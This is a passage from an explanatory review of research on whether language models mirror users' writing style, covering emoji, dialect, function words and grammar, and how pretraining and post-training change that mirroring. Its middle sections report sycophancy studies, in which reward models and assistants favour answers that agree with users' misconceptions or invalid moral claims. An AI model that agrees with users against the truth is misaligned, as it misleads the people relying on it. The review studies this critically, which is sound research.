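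The interview prompt also never asked for dialect. It gave the model a city, a gender and an African American identity, and told it to talk naturally. The prompt for tweets did ask for African American Vernacular English, and there Gemma came much closer to human rates on some features. It used the habitual "be" in 36 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 44 for people. Some of the underuse in the interviews may therefore be due to the prompt. The stories the models made up for their interviewees are harder to excuse, because they repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball or the military.

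Although the paper is from 2026, all three models date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are even older, so these numbers may not describe today's assistants.

### Copying one writer

Failure to mirror may also be a matter of skill. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this directly by giving six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then asking for that text in the person's style. The 400 authors were ordinary people who had written emails, blogs or Reddit posts, plus some journalists. A classifier trained on the authors' real writing then guessed who had written each result. The table shows how often the right author was among its top five guesses, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the imitator:

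| Type of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Author's real writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |
| Reddit | 19% | 36% | 90% |

The news scores are high even without samples, likely because each journalist covers distinct subjects that the classifier can recognize, so the improvement from samples is more informative. Samples closed about 60% of the gap between the generic version and the real author for emails, but only a third for blogs and less than a quarter for Reddit. Models therefore had the most trouble with informal writing, where people's styles vary most and a user would be most likely to notice a match.

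GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, classified nearly all the real texts as human, but only 19% of Gemini's imitation blog posts and under 1% of GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues warn that GPTZero may be better at detecting text from OpenAI's models, so the difference between the two models may be a poor measure of how well each one imitates.

Going from two samples to ten barely changed the results. The newest models tested came out in early 2025, and later ones may well be better. But if the finding holds for them, an assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations won't necessarily sound more like that user. A model that can't reproduce a blogger's style from five posts and an explicit request is also unlikely to match a user's style from a single message without being asked.

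### Why informality is easier than dialect

Inability can't be the whole explanation, since any of these models can write "ain't". Casual English is easier to match partly because the internet is full of it, whereas some dialects have few speakers and little written text. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept more features from varieties with larger populations, which is consistent with this. But they compared only eight varieties and used a country's whole population as a stand-in for the amount of training text.

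Post-training may then push the model further towards standard English if the example answers are in standard English even when the questions aren't, or if the reward model scores African American Language lower. An assistant can still be chatty in standard English.

Assistants also have a social reason for restraint, because dialects and some slang, unlike emoji, belong to particular communities. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) uses a definition on which slang often serves to establish a group's identity, exclude outsiders, or both. An assistant is an outsider to every such group, and its imitation can come across as mockery even when the grammar is right. It also has to guess who the user is from a few words. Caution is reasonable, since a standard reply may seem stiff but a bad imitation can be insulting. Some speakers may even prefer the standard reply. Speakers of the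 eight less prestigious varieties rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies about 10% more respectful than speakers of the standard varieties did, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the standard English itself may be why.

Researchers haven't settled whether an assistant should reply in a user's dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) includes a test in which a model has to pick the reply that fits the conversation's dialect, so a model that prefers standard English gets the answer wrong. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) asks in its subtitle when a model should imitate African American English. How much dialect a chatbot uses may matter as much as whether it uses any, and *Finding A Voice* (2025) points to a lack of systematic studies that control the amount.

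## What pretraining contributes and what later training changes

Pretraining alone should lead a model to match its users' writing style, because most documents keep roughly the same style throughout. Experiments on pretrained models fit this explanation, and they also suggest that later training often weakens the matching instead of creating it.

### Why predicting text leads to matching

Suppose half of all web pages are casual and the rest are formal, and that emoji appear in 20% of sentences on casual pages but only 1% on formal ones (these figures are invented). Before seeing any of a page, a good predictor would give its first sentence a 10.5% chance of containing an emoji. If that sentence contains one, the probability that the page is casual rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and the chance of an emoji in the next sentence rises to about 19%. If the first sentence has no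 emoji, that chance falls to about 9.5%. Pretraining adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the text, so it learns to use emoji more often after text that contains them.

Blevins and colleagues hypothesize that models match the style of a conversation because pretraining uses complete documents, often by a single author. They didn't test this directly. One test would be to train a second model on pages spliced together from different authors and see whether it matches style less.

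A conversation has at least two authors, and a model that predicts text well should distinguish between them. Blevins and colleagues found signs that models do. When a model wrote the sixth turn of a conversation in place of one of the people, its reply tended to resemble that person's earlier turns more than the other person's, as the real reply did. An assistant's own earlier replies may therefore draw its style away from the user's. This could be one reason GPT-4o matched its users most closely in its first reply, when it had no earlier replies to stay consistent with.

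People also repeat each other's grammar, which psychologists call structural priming. Someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT and another model, Vicuna, showed the same tendency when completing sentences. The usual explanation for people is that hearing a construction makes it temporarily easier to produce. A language model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so the effect has to come from the text it is given.

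Kandra and colleagues tested whether this happens over whole conversations. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different ways of talking and paired them up to discuss what makes a day a good day, which produced 124 usable conversations. They checked whether the grammar rules one copy used in the second half of a conversation had been used by its partner in the first half, and compared this with speakers from unrelated conversations. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher with the actual partner. The same method gave 26% for people in Switchboard, the collection of telephone calls. Those callers' function words resembled their partners' less than they resembled strangers', so people can apparently converge in grammar while diverging in other parts of style.

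In a further 506 conversations between one pair of copies, their grammar became steadily more alike. This is weaker evidence of adaptation because both were copies of GPT-4o. If each gradually returned from its assigned style to GPT-4o's default, they would become more alike without adapting to each other. The comparison with unrelated conversations largely avoids this problem. But GPT-4o had already been through post-training, so neither experiment can show which stage of training the adaptation came from. That requires comparing a pretrained model with the assistant made from it.

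### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

Blevins and colleagues made this comparison with eight pairs of models, each consisting of a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned (post-trained) version. The models were Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion.

The conversations came from DailyDialog, film scripts and interviews on NPR, the American radio network. Each model read at least the first five turns and then wrote one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards, while the other speaker's lines stayed the same. The researchers could therefore compare the model's reply with what the person had written or said at the same point. Their second baseline was a random message from another conversation in the same collection.

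They measured how closely each reply matched the message before it on four features. Two were similarity in length and in the use of function words, both calculated with the formula for style similarity. The others were the overlap in proper nouns and the share of words in the reply that were new, where fewer new words means more convergence. The table shows the DailyDialog results, averaged over the eight models of each type:

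| Feature | Random message | Real reply | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in function words | .505 | .538 | .574 | .533 |
| New words | 78.9% | 75.7% | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| Overlap in proper nouns | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Similarity in length | .663 | .691 | .680 | .678 |

Pretrained models matched function words more closely than people did and reused more of the other speaker's words. Instruction tuning moved both measures towards the human level, with function-word matching falling slightly below it. But tuned models repeated proper nouns far more often than pretrained models or people did. Blevins and colleagues note that much of this repetition came from the latest message, so tuned models may simply tend to name whatever the other speaker has just mentioned.

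Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 cases. In 44 of them, the models matched function words significantly more closely than a random message did. The models converged significantly more than humans did in 79.2% of cases for new words, 62.5% for length and 35.4% for proper nouns. For individual types of function words, the figure ranged from 10.4% to 56.25%.

The 62.5% figure for length may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix lists the same 16 length scores for the film scripts as for the radio interviews, which is almost certainly a copying error. Few models exceeded the human level on length in DailyDialog, so most of the 62.5% must come from the two collections with identical scores. The figure for new words doesn't have this problem.

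The film scripts are also a low baseline. Their characters matched each other's function words only slightly more than random lines did (.532 against .523), and the difference was significant for only one of nine types of words. A model that "overconverges" by this standard matches more than scripted characters do, but the screenwriters may not have been trying to imitate how people adjust to each other.

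### How a habit can break a match

A model's default style can interfere with matching, for example in its use of conjunctions. In one DailyDialog conversation, a shop assistant says, "Yes, our over-the-counter medicine is over there on that shelf." The largest pretrained Gemma model replied "Thank you", which matches the shop assistant's lack of conjunctions. Its tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", which doesn't match because it contains "And".

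The tuned model used more conjunctions than the real speaker in 47.0% of its replies and more than its pretrained version in 59.1%. People used conjunctions in only 39% of their replies. A model that puts conjunctions into most of its replies can't match a user who uses them only sometimes. The tuned model's similarity score for conjunctions was .405, compared with .545 for the pretrained version and .500 for people.

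The order reversed in the radio interviews, where all eight tuned models scored higher on conjunctions than any pretrained one. Interview turns averaged 48 words, compared with 13 in DailyDialog, so most of them probably contained a conjunction. A model that uses conjunctions with everybody will therefore appear to match speakers better when their turns are long. For function words overall, the gap between pretrained and tuned models also disappeared in the interviews (.525 and .527).

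Pretrained models, by contrast, can appear to match a user's style because they use a feature less than people do. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous message contained one. Most messages in DailyDialog have no quantifier, so a reply without one usually matches. Blevins and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least part of the apparent overconvergence. Some of what looks like mirroring in the table therefore comes from models giving short, plain replies to short, plain messages.

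### The same replies, compared by grammar

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, addresses part of this problem by reanalyzing the DailyDialog replies. The study broke each message down into grammar rules, such as a noun phrase made up of an article and a noun, and counted how many of those rules reappeared in the reply.

The result at first seems to contradict Blevins and colleagues. In all eight pairs, the tuned version reused more of the other speaker's rules than the pretrained version did. For the largest Gemma model, the share was 14.4% before tuning and 22.6% after. Every tuned model also reused more than the real speaker did.

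But the tuned models' replies contained more grammar rules of every sort, so they were more likely to share rules with any message. The odds that a tuned reply shared a given rule with an unrelated message were about twice those for a pretrained reply. Replacing the unrelated message with the one the reply answered multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for pretrained models but only 2.4 for tuned models. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, the tuned models' odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower than the pretrained models'.

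With reply size held constant, every pretrained model had odds of reusing a rule roughly 2 to 2.5 times those of people. Of the eight tuned models, five still had higher odds than people, but by smaller amounts, and the other three did not differ detectably from people.

In the emoji formula, g = d + m × u, instruction tuning seems to have raised d, the general tendency, and lowered m, the response to the particular user. A simple count of overlaps combines both effects, so it can rise while mirroring falls.

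As with the repeated nouns in WildChat, some of the remaining effect may be due to topic, since some subjects call for particular constructions. Tuning may also have changed the content of the replies as well as their length, so comparing replies of equal size doesn't show what would happen if a model were made to write shorter ones. Still, the grammar results agree with the function-word results from everyday dialogue, even after accounting for reply length, the most obvious alternative explanation.

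All of this evidence comes from unusual conversations. Replies were limited to 40 tokens, about two sentences, so a tuned model inclined to write three paragraphs with headings could not do so. The models were also continuing conversations between other people, in the role of a customer or an interview guest, rather than answering requests for help. DailyDialog and the film scripts are invented dialogue, and radio interviews are hardly casual chat. The models are all open ones with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and larger assistants with heavier post-training could differ in either direction.

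### The style that post-training adds

Longer texts make the default style easier to see. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and podcast transcripts, and had them write the next 500. The tuned models were instructed to keep the style, tone and diction of the original, while the pretrained models received only the text.

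The tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's description of a wrestler who "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". They also used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "consumption") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie", "tapestry" and "palpable" over 100 times as often as people. Pretrained Llama 3 models stayed much closer to human rates, so the researchers attribute most of these differences to instruction tuning.

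The habits were regular enough to identify the writer. A classifier used 66 features of grammar and wording to label each text as written by a person or by one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It labeled only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. Making a model larger evidently did little to change its style, while tuning changed it a lot.

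Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on British English with models from several companies. They scored each continuation on six broad dimensions of style, such as how narrative or informational it was, and compared it with the author's own continuation. To account for normal variation in a person's writing, they also measured how much the author's style changed between the first half of the text and the second.

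The pretrained version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human originals. Its average shift was about the same size as the difference between the two halves of a human text. Davinci-002, an old pretrained model from OpenAI, also came very close. Most of the tuned models shifted in similar directions. Their writing was more informational than the originals and spelled out references that the human authors had left to context.

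If style matching depends on a model's training text, it should be worse in languages with less text online. When Milička and colleagues repeated the test in Czech, the best model drifted about as far as the worst models did in English. The comparison is rough because the Czech test used a different set of dimensions, but the gap is large. No pretrained model worked properly in Czech, so the researchers could measure the effect of tuning only in English.

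These two studies treated pretrained and tuned models differently, which complicates the comparison. A pretrained model can only continue a text, whereas a tuned one has to be told to continue it and may instead answer questions in the text or summarize it. The tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts. Such failures reveal little about its style, but they can't explain the use of the word "tapestry".

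The default style also shows up when models edit or imitate people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, even when asked for minimal edits to an essay. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated people's reviews, and each model's imitations still formed their own recognizable cluster.

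### A few words that set the tone

An older experiment shows where in a reply this style enters. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. For each token in its answers, they gave the pretrained version the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how it ranked the token the tuned version had chosen.

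The pretrained model's top choice of token matched the tuned model's 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's choice was among the pretrained model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens the pretrained model ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some") and the beginning of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the key fact, "Chihuahua", was the pretrained model's first choice too. The two models differed most near the beginning of an answer and less as it went on.

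The 77.7% partly measures how well the pretrained model matches the tuned one, because the pretrained model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", a good predictor will continue in the voice of a polite assistant, just as it writes more emoji after emoji. On its own, the pretrained model might have repeated the question or made up several more. A few changed words at the start can set the style of everything after them, so post-training may change how a model writes more than the 77.7% suggests.

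Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a system prompt and as few as three example answers in a polite, well-organized style, and the models then answered new requests in much the same style. On the researchers' own tests, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned models. An assistant's default style can therefore come from the same ability that produces mirroring, with the examples taking the place of the user's messages.

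### Which part of post-training is responsible

Pretrained models already match the style of a conversation, often more closely than people do, so preference training can't be the only source of mirroring. Post-training as a whole seems to reduce mirroring in everyday dialogue, most likely because a model with a strong default style adopts less of the user's, as Durandard and colleagues suggested for larger assistants.

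Weaker matching after instruction tuning doesn't show that raters dislike matching. Instruction tuning combines imitation of example answers with learning from preferences, and comparing the model before and after tuning gives only the total effect. If imitation lowered m, the response to the user's style, by 0.3 and preference learning raised it by 0.1, the tuned model would match less than the pretrained one even though raters had rewarded matching. Separating the two effects would require testing a copy of the same model saved between the stages, which none of these studies did.

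Lin and colleagues found that tuning had changed the style of Vicuna and Mistral in much the same way as Llama 2's, even though Vicuna and the tuned Mistral had learned only from example answers, with no preference stage. The pretrained versions ranked 5% to 7% of the tuned models' tokens below their top three choices, and many of these tokens were the same across models, such as "However" and "Here". Imitation alone is evidently enough to create an assistant's style. But developers often collect example answers from models such as GPT-4, which had itself been through preference training, so raters' preferences may still have shaped that style indirectly.

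Preference training might also reward mirroring directly. Eberstadt raises this possibility because people tend to judge others more favorably who seem similar to them, but the replies in these experiments don't record anyone choosing between a reply that matched the user's style and one that didn't.

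## Whether people prefer an assistant that matches them

Few studies directly test whether people prefer an assistant that matches their writing style. The closest estimate from preference data suggests that raters prefer matching only slightly, if at all. In a preregistered experiment, people were more satisfied with a chatbot that kept one style than with one that tried to follow theirs. Both results have serious limitations, and much of the research that seems relevant measures something else, such as a preference for agreement or for informal writing in general.

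### How a taste for matching would show up in the data

Take two answers, A and B, that differ only in their emoji. Let e be +1 if A has more emoji and −1 if B does. As before, u is +1 if the user wrote with emoji and −1 if not, d is the rater's taste for emoji in general, and m is the taste for a match. The log-odds that A wins (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are then

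d × e + m × e × u

An analysis that looks only at the answers leaves out the second term and fits a single number b, so that the log-odds are b × e. If raters only like a match (d = 0, m = 0.4) and half the users write with emoji, the emoji answer wins half the time, so the best-fitting b is log(50/50), which is zero. The analyst will report that emoji make no difference, and will be more confident of this with more data, even though emoji changed the odds in every comparison.

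In the regression, the analyst has to multiply the user's style by the difference between the answers. Adding the user's style as a separate term doesn't help predict which answer wins, because both answers respond to the same message.

If the two groups of users aren't equally large, b depends on the mix. With the same raters (d = 0, m = 0.4), the results would be:

| Users who write with emoji | Emoji answer wins | Reported effect (b) |
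|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57.9% | +0.32 |
| 75% | 54.9% | +0.20 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 45.1% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 42.1% | −0.32 |

When preferences are this weak, b is roughly d plus m times the average of u. So two teams could study raters with identical tastes and report opposite effects of emoji only because their users wrote differently.

A small effect of matching also takes a lot of data to detect. If matching led emoji users to choose the answer with emoji 53% of the time and other users to choose it 47% of the time, a study would need about 1,100 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Large preference datasets have that many choices, but most experiments with volunteers don't.

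Even a clearly positive m has two possible explanations. People may enjoy being answered in their own style, or people who like emoji may both write with them and choose replies that contain them. In the second case, they would pick the emoji reply even after typing a plain message. The difference hardly matters for training, because an assistant trained on either pattern learns to answer emoji with emoji, but it does matter for the claim that people like being mirrored. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the same person's choices change with how that person wrote.

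### An estimate from Anthropic's data

The regression by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to estimating m, because one of its features was which answer better matched the user's writing style. That feature depends on the user's message as well as the two answers, so its weight measures a preference for matching rather than for a particular style.

Sharma and colleagues plotted each feature's effect as the chance that people prefer an answer with more of it when the two answers are otherwise equal. Matching the user's beliefs ranks first of the 23 features, and style matching ranks eighth, just below persuasiveness and just above a higher reading age. The strongest features changed the chance by only about 6 percentage points, so style matching changed it by less.

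The researchers repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and saw much the same trends. They also checked whether the regression could separate the effects of the different features. The only serious problem was separating agreement with beliefs the user stated from agreement with beliefs the user implied, so they combined the two. The estimate for style matching is therefore unlikely to reflect the effect of agreeing with the user.

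The apparent preference for matching could still be a preference for something else, since the instructions to GPT-4 counted detail as part of style. If someone asks a detailed question and GPT-4 labels the more detailed answer the better match, some of the weight on matching will reflect a preference for detail. The regression includes related features, such as how informative and how rigorous an answer is, which should absorb part of this effect, but it has no feature for length. It also can't show whether raters liked a match in emoji, slang or sentence length, because the label covers all of them at once.

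Preference data can show whether people like a style only if the answers they compare differ in it. If neither answer ever contains slang, the choices can't show whether people who write in slang want slang back. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from early assistants, so people may have stronger preferences about styles those assistants rarely used, even if their overall preference for matching is weak.

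### A taste for agreement

Research on sycophancy is about beliefs, though people often cite it as evidence that users like an assistant to match their writing style. Style can distort even how researchers measure agreement.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a truthful one 95% of the time. However, the truthful answers were curt, along the lines of "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 drafts because a reward model scored it highly. The result therefore reflects detail and polish as much as agreement.

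The reward model usually scored the truthful answer above the sycophantic one when the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, but it scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets to measure how much people prefer answers that agree with them. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection from which Sharma and colleagues took their data. In Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly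 endorsing it, and also judged whether the claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
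| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

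Both answers agreed with the user equally in 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs, 52% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 70% of the Community Alignment pairs. Without these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. So the gap between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes mostly from their different shares of ties, while people in Community Alignment did care less about agreement.

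People who prefer the more agreeable answer may simply prefer the correct one, since an answer that endorses a valid claim is also correct. A preference for agreement with invalid claims would be the best evidence of a taste for flattery, but the datasets conflict on whether people have that preference. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, but people in Community Alignment slightly favored disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure to agree is limited to particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to raters.

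They also found that raters favored agreement more when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement. This dependence on the user is the same kind of effect as m. When the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. If the preference for agreement varies this much between datasets, the preference for a matching style could as well, and Sharma and colleagues estimated the latter in only one.

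Agreement can come from sources other than human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scores from an AI judge. They chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favor sycophantic answers. After 1,000 training steps, grading rules that emphasized these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down. Across 14 existing models, inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

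### What happens before preference training

If raters' choices were the main cause of a habit, the habit should grow sharply when a model learns from those choices. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy by comparing copies of each model from before and after preference training.

Researchers ran three tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). The tests measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's opinions, and spared the user's feelings when giving advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

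Imitating example answers often had a much larger effect than preference training. OLMo 3's sycophancy on the advice test rose from 52.9% after pretraining to 83.9% after imitation and 87.9% after preference training. But Tülu 3 became less likely to give in to objections, doing so 59.0% of the time before imitation, 50.9% after it and 45.1% after preference training.

Yang and colleagues argue that responsibility lies more with developers' choice of training data than with raters. This is reasonable for these three models, but raters may still bear some responsibility, because their taste can also influence a model through example answers from older assistants. All three models are also small, and none was trained using reinforcement learning from a reward model, as Claude 2 was.

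An assistant can have a habit that raters like without having learned it from them. To test whether this is true of style matching, researchers could run the same comparison and measure how much each copy of the assistant changes its style when the user's style changes.

### Informal on Reddit, neutral in PRISM

If people prefer assistants that match their style, raters should favor casual answers in datasets where users write casually and formal answers in datasets where users write formally. Preference datasets roughly fit this pattern.

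In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched for features that predict which answer people choose, without specifying those features in advance. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text, and subtracted one from the other. They then described the difference using a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each input with only a few features, in this case about four out of 32.

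For each feature, GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which the feature was prominent and described it in words. The researchers kept only the descriptions that another model could apply to new pairs with some success. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

Informal or slangy language raised an answer's win rate by 7 percentage points in the Reddit data, while a neutral and formal tone raised it by 9 in the PRISM conversations. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-5 to judge the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored an informal, expressive tone, but PRISM users disliked it, and their dislike was the largest effect of all. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

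A taste for matching could produce this pattern. Suppose 90% of the Reddit users and 30% of the PRISM users wrote informally (these figures are invented). The average u would be +0.8 on Reddit and −0.4 in PRISM. Raters with d = 0 and m = 0.25 would then appear to like informality on Reddit (b of about +0.2) and dislike it in PRISM (about −0.1). But the two averages can't distinguish this from a case where nobody cares about matching and d is +0.2 for Reddit's voters and −0.1 for PRISM's raters.

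There are also good reasons to expect d to differ. The Reddit answers are comments written by people, and most of the votes come from readers who didn't ask the question. A funny comment may win because it entertains those readers, whether or not it resembles the original post. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects like abortion and religion, where a flippant joke would be unwelcome however casually someone typed. The difference between these datasets is suggestive, but it could easily come from the audience and the topic.

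Chatbot Arena would allow a better test, because its voters rate answers to their own prompts. Researchers could sort the prompts by how informal they are and see whether an informal answer gains more from informal prompts. Movva and colleagues didn't do this, since they built their features from the answers alone. They did try adding the prompt to the embeddings, but this didn't improve their predictions of people's choices. If matching had a large influence, the prompt might have helped. This is only weak evidence against matching, because the embeddings may represent a prompt's topic much better than its style. Movva and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the answers already reveal the important details of the prompt.

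The researchers also looked at individual differences, since Community Alignment records who made each choice. Most of its raters prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs, and people differed more on this than on any other preference. Adjusting for each person's preference, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved the predictions slightly. An assistant that gives everybody the format most people prefer will therefore annoy a sizable minority. But we don't know whether the people who prefer paragraphs also write in them. If they don't, an assistant could give them what they want by learning from their past choices, but not by copying the style of their messages.

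### A chatbot that tried to follow its users

Preference datasets record choices between answers, but they usually don't show how it feels to talk to an assistant that matches your style. To learn that, researchers have to let people talk to one.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that people would prefer an assistant that matches them. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, cite studies of human conversations in which similar use of function words was correlated with greater rapport, more cohesive groups and more stable relationships, though people who already get along may start to talk alike. They also cite experiments in which a chatbot's alignment with its users made tasks feel less demanding or made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. The gain in trust was concentrated among users with a considerate, less involved way of talking.

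They preregistered their own experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They had 162 American adults talk for ten minutes with a companion chatbot based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The static version used a system prompt with the instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" throughout. In the adaptive version, before each reply, software counted the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

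Brandt and Wang predicted that people would prefer the adaptive version. Instead, the static one got significantly higher ratings on three of seven outcomes. The table shows each outcome's p-value and ω², the estimated share of the variation in ratings that the choice of version explains:

| Outcome | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | .009 | .035 |
| Perceived human-likeness | .022 | .027 |
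| Perceived personalization | .046 | .019 |
| Trust | .056 | .016 |
| Engagement | .072 | .013 |
| Rapport | .093 | .011 |
| Social presence | .151 | .006 |

These effects are modest. The reported difference in satisfaction is 0.35 standard deviations. With seven outcomes, there was a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck. None would remain significant after either of the usual corrections for seven tests, Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. Satisfaction comes closest, but its p-value would have to be about .007 or lower.

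The participants also rated whether the chatbot seemed to adapt to how they talked. The static version, which had no instruction to adapt, scored 4.14 out of 5 and the adaptive one 3.74. Brandt and Wang report this difference as 0.48 standard deviations, though the printed averages and spreads imply about 0.43. Participants may have been judging whether the chatbot responded sensibly to what they said, which has little to do with how often it used articles and prepositions.

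The experiment compared an adaptive chatbot, which kept receiving new style instructions, with a static one that didn't. On average, their similarity to users in function words didn't differ significantly. Similarity declined during the conversation with the static chatbot and held up better with the adaptive one, by 0.006 per turn. Brandt and Wang therefore overstate the difference when they call it a paradox that the adaptive system was objectively better at matching but seemed worse at it.

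This makes it a poor test of whether people like being matched, but a better test of whether this method of adapting works. Brandt and Wang suggest the reason for the result is that frequent changes of style made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept breaking character. They reached this idea after exploring the data and recommend testing it separately. Another possible explanation is that a small model writes worse when it has more instructions to follow.

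A cleaner experiment would fix the chatbot's style after the user's first few messages, giving half the participants a style close to their own and half a style far from it. Both chatbots would then be equally consistent, and only the match would differ. The experiment would also need more people than Brandt and Wang's, which was planned to detect medium-sized effects, or about half a standard deviation between two groups. An experiment of that size could easily miss a preference as small as the one in Anthropic's data.

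The same participants were also divided into three groups. One group created a picture for the chatbot by describing it, one chose from ready-made animal pictures, and one had no picture. Those who created a picture reported more rapport than those who chose one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), but neither group differed significantly from people with no picture. Brandt and Wang recommend giving users visible control over a chatbot instead of adapting it invisibly. For writing style, that would mean letting people ask for the tone they want, an option the experiment didn't include.

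### Dialect

Dialect is a harder test of whether people want an assistant that matches them, because raters' judgments, reward model scores and users' preferences can all differ from one another.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) gave reward models paired texts in African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on average for the African American Language texts, and frequently gave those texts lower scores. The models also tended to favor replies in White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language.

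Here e is +1 for the reply in African American Language, and u is +1 for a prompt in it. A reward model that strongly favored matching would have a large m and would score that reply higher whenever u is +1. These models evidently have a negative d that outweighs whatever m they have. Their m could still be above zero, since they might penalize the dialect less when the user writes in it. But an assistant trained on their scores would learn to answer in mainstream English either way. This also shows why a reward model's scores are a poor guide to what a dialect's speakers want. If few of them were among the raters, the model had little chance to learn it.

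The speakers themselves don't always want a match either. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the style of the message, native speakers found its replies less formal but more stereotyping. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants answered questions using suggestions from an assistant that wrote either in standard American English or in the variety they said they used.

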